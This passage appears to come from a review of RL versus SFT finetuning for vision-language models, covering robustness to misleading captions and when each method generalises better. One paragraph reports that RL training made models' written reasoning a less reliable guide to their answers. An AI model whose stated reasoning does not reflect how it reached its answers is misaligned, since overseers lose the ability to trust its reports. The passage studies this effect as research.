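A model's reasoning matters more when the text in the prompt is wrong. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tests models by pairing a picture with a misleading caption or a false piece of reasoning. A prompt might describe four cups when the picture shows three. Accuracy and confidence dropped substantially in open models trained with RL. Closed commercial models failed in similar ways but were much more robust, so the weakness isn't inherent to the task.

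The paper also reports that RL raised benchmark accuracy but made the models' written reasoning a less reliable guide to their answers. Training on deliberately misleading examples made the models more robust but did not by itself stop this loss of reliability. The abstract mentions no SFT comparison, so these findings show a limit of RL without establishing that SFT does better.

A false caption also tests almost the opposite of a changed card rule, because the model must rely on the picture over the prompt, whereas the card game requires it to follow the prompt over its habits. Better transfer to new instructions therefore gives no reason to expect better resistance to misleading text, and training that improves one could weaken the other.

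### Conditions that separate these results

RL outperformed SFT most clearly when the model could already do the task some of the time and the SFT data contained only bare answers or reasoning in a rigid or unfamiliar form. In these cases, the test changed the pictures, the answer format or the wording of a rule, but required the same underlying skill.

SFT matched or outperformed RL when a capable teacher supplied correct, detailed reasoning, the student was strong enough to learn from it, and training lasted long enough to get past the early dip in performance. The evidence that SFT can outperform RL is much stronger for text models than for VLMs. In VLMs, Lu and colleagues found the two methods nearly equal, and Chen, Yu and colleagues still found RL ahead on average.

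On some tests, the advantage disappeared because both methods failed, not because SFT did better. These tests required the model to combine skills learned from pictures, to apply a skill learned from text to pictures, or to get a long series of steps right, such as completing a whole route under the new navigation rule. On the questions that combined skills, Li and colleagues' intermediate rewards probably helped because they gave credit for the parts of a solution the model could already get right.
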